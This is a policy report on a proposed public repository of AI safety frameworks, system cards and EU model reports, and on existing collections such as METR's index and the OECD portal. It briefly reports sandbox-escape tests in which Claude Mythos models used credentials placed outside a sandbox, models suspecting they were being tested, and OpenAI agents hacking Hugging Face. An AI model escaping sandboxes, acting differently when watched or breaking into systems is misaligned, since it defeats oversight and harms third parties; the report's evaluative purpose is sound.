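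The report must list the versions of the model that people will use and explain how their risks differ. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. When the newer Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it is about biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone who wants to understand the risks of Fable 5.2 may therefore need the system cards for all three models.

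Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe who decided to go ahead and how, and state the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has a short example. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it was only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A new version of Opus without those weaknesses would be an obvious reason to reopen the question.

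Measure 7.3 requires the company to supply all test results that help explain the risks. The company must describe how it ran and scored the tests, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same tasks, if it has that comparison. It must compare the risks with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can form its own view of the results.

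One of Anthropic's recent tests shows why readers need to know the method behind a result. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. In 3.1% of them, the model used login details or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox, Help Net Security reports. Mythos 5.1 had done so in 21%. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the scenarios were impossible to solve without escaping. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that Mythos 5.2 escapes in about one of every thirty ordinary tasks. The results are good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than its predecessor, but much weaker evidence of how often it would escape in normal use.

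The company must also describe every safeguard and its limitations, and say which kinds of attacker its security measures are meant to stop. It then outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Companies will probably leave those plans out of any public version because they would be useful to competitors.

Under Measure 7.4, the report includes or links to available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. The company must explain its choice of independent evaluator or, if it used none, show that it qualified for an exception.

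Under Measure 7.5, developers report anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a training method that makes AI development much cheaper, or reasoning that people can no longer follow. Anthropic's 5.2 models may be an example. They suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. If other developers' models show the same tendency, regulators may have to rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring afterwards.

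The public summary of an EU Model Report can be high-level, so a company could leave out the samples, the details of its tests and the conditions that would overturn its argument. A system card can contain more than the summary, so the repository should hold both.

### How the documents change

Under Measure 1.3, a company must assess its framework every 12 months after it places a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. A serious incident or a planned change in how the company develops models could prompt an earlier assessment. The assessment covers the models the company expects to build and use over the next 12 months, any past failures to follow the framework, and the reasons for those failures.

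That list of failures would be among the most useful things for an outsider to read. But the measure places it in the assessment, not the framework. Under Measure 10.2 the public gets only summaries of frameworks and model reports, so the company could keep the list private and still comply with the Code.

Under Measure 7.6, a company may need to write a new model report if the model receives more training or access to new tools, or if people change how they use it. It may also need one after an incident involving another company's similar model, or if the original tests turn out to have been misleading. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before it releases the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time".

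Because reports are also updated every six months, a model that stays at the top of a company's range for a year and changes during that time could have three or more reports, each with its own version number and changelog.

Changelogs vary in detail. For version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic lists five changes and gives reasons for most of them. For version 3.0, it gives two sentences, calling the new text "a comprehensive rewrite" and linking to an explanation elsewhere. A repository that saved the policy without the linked page would lose most of the explanation.

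### A record for each document

Each document would need a short record, like an entry in a library catalogue. No law or code prescribes a record for a central collection of these documents, so the fields in the table are design choices, though existing rules require developers to supply some of the information.

| Field | Question it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who is responsible for the document? | Design choice |
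| Model and variants covered | Does the document apply to the version that a particular customer uses? | Measure 7.1 requires the versions in the full EU Model Report |
| Document type | Is this a company-wide policy, a full model report or only a summary? | Design choice |
| Version | Do two people who cite the document mean the same text? | Measures 1.3 and 7.6 require a version number |
| Date of document | When did the developer write or last revise it? | Measures 1.3 and 7.6 require the date of each change |
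| Date of model release | Was the report public when people began to use the model? | California requires it in transparency reports |
| Framework version in force | Which of the company's promises applied? | Design choice |
| Earlier versions | What has the developer added, removed or reworded? | Design choice; the Code requires only a changelog |
| Reasons for redactions | What kind of material is missing, and why? | California, New York and Illinois require an explanation |
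| External evaluators | Who tested the model besides the developer? | Measure 7.4; California requires large developers to describe their role |
| Related documents | What else does a reader need in order to follow the argument? | Design choice |
| Permanent address | Will a citation still lead to this text in ten years? | Design choice |
| File hash | Has anyone altered the file? | Design choice |

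A version number isn't always enough to identify a text, as Zhu's two different copies of Meta's version 1.1 showed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates that version 14 July 2025, months after both copies. Even with both a version number and a date, a reader can't be sure which wording the institute compared.

The file hash lets two people confirm that they have the same text without comparing it line by line. A program calculates this code from the contents of a file, and changing even one comma produces a different code. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies, already keeps a 64-character hash for each version of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5.

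The code doesn't show whether a change matters. In September 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a new code for the GPT-5.5 card because OpenAI had updated background information and links displayed with it, although the safeguards in the card were the same. A repository could avoid some of these false alarms by calculating the code from the document alone, without the surrounding web page.

A count of changed sentences can overstate how much a document has changed. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) reports 251 modified sentences, but many of the edits were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. Anthropic's own changelog dates the update to 10 July, and ConductAtlas detected it on 14 July. The repository should therefore record both the date on each document and the date it saved the copy, because the saved date is the only one its maintainers can verify themselves.

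Small edits to a report can still affect a developer's promises. A copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a changelog with entries for 6 and 10 February. On 10 February, Anthropic lowered one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also changed a passage about a commitment covering "all future models" above a certain level of capability, so that it covered "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched its original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. That may well be right, but a reader needs the Opus 4.5 card to check. An earlier copy of the *System Card* (2026) has no changelog before the abstract, and both copies are dated only "February 2026".

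Keeping earlier versions in the public repository would go further than the existing rules. The Code's Transparency chapter, which Zacherl reproduces, requires signatories to keep old versions of their technical documentation for ten years after a model's release. This documentation is for the AI Office and companies that build on the model, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it.

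A record can include only what the developer declares about its redactions. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and to try to give a brief reason. The contents page of Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy has the entry "[Appendix redacted]", which shows that an appendix exists but not what it was about. The record should list the kinds of information that are missing if the developer reveals them, and otherwise state that the developer gave no description.

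### A worked record: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and dated the system card the same day. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic says it tested the model under its Responsible Scaling Policy, but doesn't say which version. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, with the month of each. The month doesn't always identify a single version, because 3.1 and 3.2 both date from April 2026, but Anthropic's changelog gives the exact days.

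| Version | In force from | Replaced on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 14 May 2025 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 24 February 2026 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 2 April 2026 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 29 April 2026 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 26 May 2026 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Latest on METR's list |

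Version 3.4 was in force when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so that is the version to use. The choice affects how a reader should understand the card. Anthropic reports that its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI, and in version 3.4 it had just clarified what kind of doubling would count. Anthropic says in the changelog that it would not cross the threshold if AI tools made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but other factors slowed it down and the overall pace stayed the same. A reader with only version 3.3 could reasonably have concluded otherwise.

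The record also needs Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with California's law and under which it also tested Opus 5.5. That framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for either, so a reader couldn't check the card's cybersecurity results against that policy alone.

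The last version of the compliance framework in Zhu's study dates from July 2026. It was probably still in force in September, but the record should mark this entry as uncertain unless someone confirms that Anthropic hadn't replaced it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators, but it introduces them with the word "including," so others may also have tested the model.

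| Field | Entry for the Opus 5.5 system card | Can a reader fill it from public pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Yes |
| Model and variants covered | Claude Opus 5.5; at least one test used a variant with reduced safety training | Yes |
| Document type | System card | Yes |
| Version | No number on the title page; identified by its date | Partly |
| Date of document | 22 September 2026 | Yes |
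| Date of model release | 22 September 2026 | Yes |
| Framework version in force | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4; Frontier Compliance Framework, probably the July 2026 version | Yes for the policy, by comparing dates; not with certainty for the compliance framework |
| Earlier versions | Any copies with different text that someone has saved | Partly; a reader can't rule out a replacement that nobody noticed |
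| Reasons for redactions | Any removals and reasons that Anthropic declares | Only as far as Anthropic declares them |
| External evaluators | Frontier Design and METR | Partly; the list may be incomplete |
| Related documents | August 2026 Risk Report, for the risk of misalignment | Yes |
| Permanent address | Assigned by the repository | No |
| File hash | Calculated from the saved file | Yes, by anyone who has the file |

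Most of the record takes a few minutes to fill in. The card concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) is low, but it relies on the August 2026 Risk Report to support that conclusion. A repository that held only the card would be missing part of the argument.

Matching a model report to a policy by date can lead to a different version from the one now on the developer's website. Anthropic published the card for Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still in force. A few weeks later it replaced that policy with a complete rewrite. A reader who opened the card in March and looked up the policy on Anthropic's website would have found the rewrite, which didn't exist when Anthropic released the model.

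Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is a harder case. It is dated 28 May 2026, two days after version 3.3 took effect with a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.3 applies by date, but Anthropic must have done most of the testing while version 3.2 was in force. The record should give the version in force on the release date, because anyone can look that up. If the developer says it tested under another version, the record should include that too.

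### Other documents worth keeping

Reports by external evaluators would be the most valuable addition. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research. thezvi argued that Anthropic couldn't be confident of this, given METR's estimate.

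The disagreement is hard to judge from either document alone. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considered reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of AI progress, which its policy distinguishes from the productivity of its researchers. The two figures may therefore be compatible, but a reader needs the METR report, the system card and version 3.4 of the policy to check. For each evaluator's report, the repository should also record exactly which model the evaluator tested.

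Some of these reports will be published after the model is released. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a company's disclosure rules for independent evaluators must generally not allow the company to delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The repository should therefore keep accepting new material for a model's entry well after the model's release. It would need the evaluator's permission to store a copy of a report, or it could link to the report instead.

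Incident summaries would help readers see whether a company had updated its model reports when it should have. The full reports to the AI Office cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in them, and companies must send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The full reports are confidential, so a public entry might contain only what the company or a regulator had chosen to disclose. Even the model's name and a date would be useful, because a reader could then look for a revised model report. If there wasn't one, the reader could ask the company why, though it might have had a good reason.

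The repository could also hold audit reports. Illinois will require annual ones from 2028, and Anthropic already promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The repository's label for Anthropic's review should make clear that it covers only procedure, not whether the company's decisions were good. Otherwise a reader might take a clean result as an independent finding that the models are safe.

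The repository should list documents that are due but missing, as well as the documents it holds. Each missing document's entry should give the rule or promise behind it, the due date and the date someone last looked for it. For example, Anthropic promises a new Risk Report every three to six months, so after the August 2026 report, the next should appear by the end of February 2027. The repository could create an empty entry for it now and fill it in when Anthropic publishes the report.

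Entries for missing documents need careful wording. If California's law covers a model and its transparency report hasn't been published when the model is released, the repository can fairly label the report "overdue". A missing EU summary should instead be labeled "no summary found; no fixed deadline", because "overdue" could falsely accuse the company. The developer should be able to add an explanation or point to a document the repository missed.

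The list would also be incomplete, because outsiders can notice a missing report only if they know the model exists, and developers may use a model internally for months before they announce it.

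## What collections already exist, and what do they hold?

No public collection seems to hold both the safety frameworks and the model reports of all the leading developers. METR links to the frameworks. The OECD publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they manage AI risks. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gathers the training-content summaries that the AI Act requires. These summaries deal with data, not safety, but raise many of the same practical problems. As of early December 2026, neither the AI Office nor California, New York or Illinois appeared to run a public collection of safety documents.

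| | METR | OECD | AI Accountability Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | A non-profit that tests AI models | An intergovernmental organisation | A university research group |
| What does it hold? | Links to safety frameworks | Companies' answers to a questionnaire | Links to training-content summaries, with grades |
| How do documents enter? | METR adds frameworks that companies have published | Companies submit them | Researchers search for them |
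| Does it keep earlier versions? | It links to versions on developers' sites | Earlier reports stay on the portal | Researchers save a copy of the text they grade |
| What does it leave out? | Model reports | Test results for particular models, and any company that doesn't volunteer | Safety documents |

### METR's index of safety frameworks

METR says it introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. It also tests models for some of the companies on its list, including Anthropic, and offers advice to developers working on a framework. METR therefore knows the documents well, but it also has an interest in the idea's success.

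METR adds a framework to the index once a company has published it, and companies don't file anything themselves. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven companies with a framework and puts NVIDIA among those that had promised one but not yet published it. By December 2025, METR had moved NVIDIA to the list of companies with a framework. It still named six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Separate notes covered IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework is for AI that runs on a user's own device.

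Those eight companies and the twelve with frameworks are the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments. METR could identify the missing frameworks because it knew which companies had promised to write one. To do the same for model reports, which the index doesn't cover, it would first need an agreed list of the models that ought to have them.

The index is also useful for tracing changes. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* preserves part of the page as it stood on 20 March 2026. At that point METR linked to two versions of OpenAI's framework, three of Google DeepMind's and five of Anthropic's. By November the number for Anthropic had reached nine. (Longterm Wiki's title and summary wrongly describe the page as an analysis of safety cases, when it is a list of company policies. A repository's catalogue entries could go wrong in the same way if nobody compared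 them with the documents.)

However, the links in the March copy lead to files that the developers control. One led to the March 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework on a portal. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the early versions from that portal, so the link probably no longer leads to the text that METR listed.

METR's entry for Meta dated the framework 3 February 2025, so someone who followed the link a year later may have read Meta's reworded version 1.1 and believed it was the February text. METR was not at fault, but it could have prevented the mistake only by saving its own copy.

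METR also compares the frameworks. Its December 2025 comparison quotes matching passages from the twelve frameworks on subjects such as when the company would stop development. METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and a description of how the company would update the framework in all twelve. Readers can consult the comparison in a few minutes instead of spending days reproducing it from the original files.

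The comparison also goes out of date quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic had published five newer versions by July 2026. Readers have to check whether each quoted passage is still in force, which the index makes fairly easy for Anthropic's policy.

### The OECD's questionnaires

The OECD hosts the documents on its own portal, which makes the portal a repository rather than an index. The portal came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether organisations were following the code.

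The resulting questionnaire was launched on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes questions based on the 11 actions, covering topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Participation is voluntary. Companies can submit the online form at any time, and the OECD encourages yearly updates.

The OECD publishes the answers in full under the company's name. It does not review, verify or redact them first, and it tells companies to leave out anything confidential. Readers therefore see no redactions, but they can't tell what a company left out. The OECD also says that taking part doesn't certify that a company follows the Hiroshima code or show that it complies with any other rules.

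Older reports stay on the portal, so a reader can compare the one Anthropic published in April 2025 with the one from October 2026. Some of the differences may come from the questionnaire itself, which the OECD revised between the two reports.

The OECD (2026) launched that revision, version 2.0, on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it at an event on 2 June. The new form has different questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that only use AI. According to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), the OECD wanted to extend the scheme beyond large model developers, especially to small and medium-sized firms.

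The number of reports has grown quickly. The OECD published the first group in April 2025, and *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the 19 organisations in it. The OECD counts 25 reports in the first round, which it analysed the same year. By 30 November 2026 the portal had 60 reports, 31 of them published on 2 October.

Much of this growth has little to do with frontier models. The contributors in 2026 include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Their answers may help other organisations that use AI, but a reader interested in catastrophic risks has to look for the few companies that build the most capable models.

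Six of the twelve companies with a published safety framework had filed at least one report with the OECD: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft filed in 2025 and again in 2026. Google filed in 2025 and appears to have filed again in 2026. Amazon's only report dates from October 2025, and Cohere filed for the first time in 2026. Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic had filed nothing.

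When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named about 55 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the portal by the end of November. Mistral AI was among those that had not yet filed, and it had also not published a safety framework at METR's last count. The rest may still file, because the pledges had no firm deadline and 1 September was only the cut-off for inclusion in the OECD's next analysis.

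Even a full set of questionnaires would not replace model reports. A questionnaire covers a company's general practices, while a model report gives the results of applying them to one model. For example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A reader wouldn't expect to find this in Anthropic's answers to the OECD, and it couldn't be there anyway, because the answers are for the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic released the model in September. A company could also describe an excellent testing process to the OECD and then cut it short for a particular release.

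The OECD questionnaire resembles a safety framework more than a model report, since it describes the whole company. But a framework contains commitments, and California can penalise a large developer that breaks them, whereas an answer to the OECD mostly describes what the company does now. A false answer about catastrophic risk might breach California's ban on misleading statements, but someone other than the OECD would have to notice it.

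Companies are easier to compare in the portal than in a folder of frameworks, because those with the same role answer the same questions. A reader can compare, for example, how Microsoft and OpenAI say they report incidents without having to find where each company put the information. The safety documents have no such common format.

### The AI Accountability Lab's search for training-content summaries

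Providers write their training-content summaries on a six-page template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. The summaries are meant to help people such as authors and privacy regulators enforce their rights, and they contain little or no information about whether a model is dangerous. They are still relevant to a repository of safety documents because researchers have recorded what happened when they tried to find all the summaries that providers had published separately.

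The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a provider must put the summary on its official website and on every public channel where it distributes the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market. This should make the summary easy to find for anyone already on the model's page, but it doesn't give readers a single place to find all providers' summaries.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries using search engines, with phrases such as "public summary of training content", and the web search features of AI services including ChatGPT. They then manually checked the pages where providers distribute their models, the legal sections of company websites, and technical papers. Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and the third works at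 Mozilla, which funded the study.

One search began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no documents. It then used an index of open-source models to identify other providers, and by January 2026 it had found five documents. They came from Microsoft, Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI.

The five documents were in different places. Hugging Face had made an interactive web page that was hard to save. The Swiss AI Initiative had uploaded a PDF next to its model, and SpeakLeash had a PDF on its own website. Bria AI linked to a file on Google Drive from a page about security and compliance. Microsoft's document, "data_summary_card.md", was stored with its Phi-4 model. It contained no statement that it was the summary the AI Act requires. The researchers included it because its structure resembled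 the template, but they weren't sure Microsoft had intended it as that summary.

The researchers saved a PDF of each document before grading it, in case the provider changed it. Their website is mainly an index of links to the providers' originals, but the saved copies make it possible to check later what text they graded.

#### How the grades work

The researchers give each summary separate grades for transparency and usefulness. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether people can obtain the document and understand it well enough to act on it.

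In *Methodology*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the 242 checks they wrote for the template. A summary gets one point for passing a check, half a point for partly passing and none for failing. They weight the checks from 1 to 25 by importance, skip any that don't apply, average the scores across the sections and convert the result to a letter grade. An A+ needs at least 95%, a C needs 50%, and anything below 25% is an F.

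One researcher graded each of the first five documents and another checked the grades. They recorded no disagreements, but that would be more reassuring if both had graded independently. The weights were also a matter of judgment, and the researchers had not yet tested the system with providers or the summaries' intended users. The grades are careful expert opinion, and the AI Office could disagree about whether a summary complies with the law.

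The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest in January, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. In one template field about training data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

These are some of the grades on the lab's page in early December 2026:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
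|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Ten summaries scored at least a B+ on both qualities, and none came from the twelve companies with safety frameworks. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This seems right about the cost of the paperwork, but some small providers also have less to explain. Bria AI, for example, says it trained its model only on licensed data, and the template has relatively few questions about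 such data.

The large companies lost marks partly for being vague. In August the lab complained that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which dated edition they had used. None listed the websites they had crawled, although the template calls for this.

#### What the search says about scattered documents

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries on 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. The lab had graded 38 of them, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It believed that about 20 models lacked a required summary. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries, graded 64 and listed 46 models without one.

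Both the number of summaries found and the number missing had roughly doubled in four months. Providers kept releasing models, and the lab may have checked more of the older ones, so the increase in missing summaries doesn't necessarily mean that providers were getting worse at publishing. The two numbers also measure slightly different things, since one summary can cover several models.

Some of the early gaps probably arose because there was no document to find, so a central website wouldn't have filled them. The researchers found nothing from Google or OpenAI, and in January both companies told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rule required.

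By August, many of the large companies had published summaries, but the AI Accountability Lab still had trouble finding them. It says it came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. The lab's researchers were experienced, knew the document's exact title and had spent months looking. A journalist with only an afternoon to search would probably have concluded that some of the summaries didn't exist.

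The lab also had trouble working out which models a document covered. Google had published one summary for a whole family of models, though the lab thought some of them had been trained in significantly different ways. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Luna summary might be enough if OpenAI built Sol from Luna, but the lab couldn't tell from the public documents whether it had. Sol was still on the lab's list of missing summaries in December, and the lab asks anyone who finds a missing summary to get in touch.

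This is the closest thing to measured evidence of the difficulties scattered publication causes, but it has limits. The researchers didn't record their hours or compare their search with one in a central collection. Training-content summaries also come from many more providers than safety documents do, including small research groups and makers of image models. System cards for the most capable models are usually easier to find because developers announce them along with the models. A repository of safety documents would therefore probably save less time on the first search than one of training-content summaries. Readers could still be just as unsure which model a document covers, or whether a document they can't find exists.

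Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office consider a central portal for all the training-content summaries, with an online form to guide providers through the required information. They say this would make the documents easier to find and the rule easier to enforce. The form could also reduce the differences in layout that had slowed the grading. The researchers found that providers interpreted even the AI Office's single template in different ways, so a portal that accepted any file a company uploaded would solve only part of the problem.

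The lab's table also shows that a collection based on a legal duty can include companies that stay out of voluntary schemes. Meta and xAI have filed nothing with the OECD, but both have published training-content summaries, as has NVIDIA. Meta had also refused to sign the Code of Practice. The summaries vary in quality.

### Smaller trackers and archives

Kieran Maynard also collects training-content summaries and, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, describes a small dataset that puts them in a comparable form. Two separate projects are searching for the same documents, so some of the effort is probably wasted.

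The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, built a tracker to judge the frameworks of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments. According to its press release of 19 February 2025 (EIN Presswire, 2025), most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of their promise. METR already listed frameworks from Meta and xAI but deliberately avoids judging them, so a reader who used only its index could have thought that both companies had done what they promised.

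The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) announces the commitments but can't show which companies went on to publish frameworks. The government last updated the page on 7 February 2025, to add new signatories, and METR dates Microsoft's framework to the following day.

AGORA, the archive of AI laws, has an entry for the same commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to AGORA, the entry's summary is based on a copy collected on 22 September 2024, before the UK government added the later signatories. AGORA labels the commitments as a private company's proposal that has not yet been enacted, although the companies had already agreed to them in May 2024. Labels designed for laws can mislead readers about voluntary promises, so a repository of safety documents would need its own labels.

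ConductAtlas comes closest to an archive of system cards, though it saves only some of them. Zhu's collection has the earlier texts of frameworks, which METR's links may no longer lead to, but Zhu assembled it for a single study.

Someone investigating Claude Opus 5.5 could find much of the relevant material through three collections. METR's index leads to the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that was in force. The OECD portal has Anthropic's general account of its practices, and the AI Accountability Lab links to the model's training-content summary, which it was still grading in December. None of the three provides the system card or the August 2026 Risk Report, which contain Anthropic's case that the model is safe enough to release, so the reader would have to get those from Anthropic.

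## How does a repository help hold developers to account?

A reader who has gathered every document on a model still can't make the developer do anything. Another person or body has to take up what the reader finds, question the company and have some way to press it to change. A repository makes parts of this work much easier but doesn't help with others.

### What accountability involves

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday use of the word, which often means little more than good behaviour. Bovens had EU officials in mind, but the definition also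 fits companies. For instance, California's Attorney General is a forum for OpenAI because the office can ask whether OpenAI followed its framework and seek a penalty if it didn't.

A forum doesn't need legal powers. Bovens says it can be a journalist, and he counts bad publicity as a consequence. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. Many audit offices can expose waste but rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, the Midas Project can publish an allegation against OpenAI but needs the Attorney General, the press or OpenAI's customers to act on it.

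Bovens treats transparency as a condition for accountability, not a form of it, because a company can publish information that nobody in particular examines. A developer that posts a system card is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone can demand an explanation and it has something to lose by refusing. A repository is therefore not a forum in itself, although its maintainers could act as a weak one by asking companies about missing documents and publishing the replies.

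In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen American and international disclosure policies, including nutrition labels and corporate financial reports. They describe how such policies work as an "action cycle", in which users notice and understand the new information and change what they do, and the companies that disclosed it notice the change and respond. For example, a restaurant that has to display a poor hygiene grade may lose customers and clean its kitchen. The grade won't lead to a cleaner kitchen if diners ignore it, or if the owner blames the weather for the lost business.

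Fung and colleagues found that disclosed information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. An earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), argued that disclosure is effective when the information becomes part of the routines by which people already make decisions. This condition is hard for AI safety documents to meet, because few people will compare system cards before they choose a chatbot. A bank that buys access to a model is a more promising user. If its purchasing department had to check the repository for an up-to-date model report before renewing the contract, the developer would have a commercial reason to publish one on time.

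Disclosure remains political even when the website is well designed. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure* on newer technology, argues that information technology can help at each step of the cycle, but that disclosure policies remain subject to the same political and economic pressures. Disclosure burdens a few companies, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else, so the companies have much more reason to lobby over what they must publish than any single reader does.

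### From a document to a consequence

The table breaks the process into four steps for AI safety documents.

| Step | Who has to do it | What a repository changes |
|---|---|---|
| A document falls due | Lawmakers set a rule, or a developer makes a promise | Nothing, though it can record the rule or promise |
| Someone sees whether the document exists | Journalists, researchers or regulators | Much cheaper, because readers check one list instead of many websites |
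| Someone compares the document with earlier versions, other companies' documents and the developer's conduct | Readers with some technical knowledge | Much cheaper for earlier versions, somewhat cheaper for other companies, little help with conduct |
| Someone with power acts | Regulators, courts, legislators or large customers | Little, apart from better evidence |

A repository helps least with comparing developers' documents with their conduct, which is often the most important part of holding them to account. Outsiders can use the documents to check that a company promised to test a model and later reported that it had, but they depend on independent evaluators, employees who speak up, and incidents to learn whether the company tested it properly.

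The process also can't start without a rule or a promise. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico. No document was due under SB 53, so even a complete list of overdue documents would not have included the incident.

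### A late report: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model yet. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published the model card. Critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the White House and, in 2024, at an international summit. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already run safety tests, and that it would publish the card when the model went into full production. However, Google had already opened the model to all users of its free service.

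When the card appeared, it was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow.

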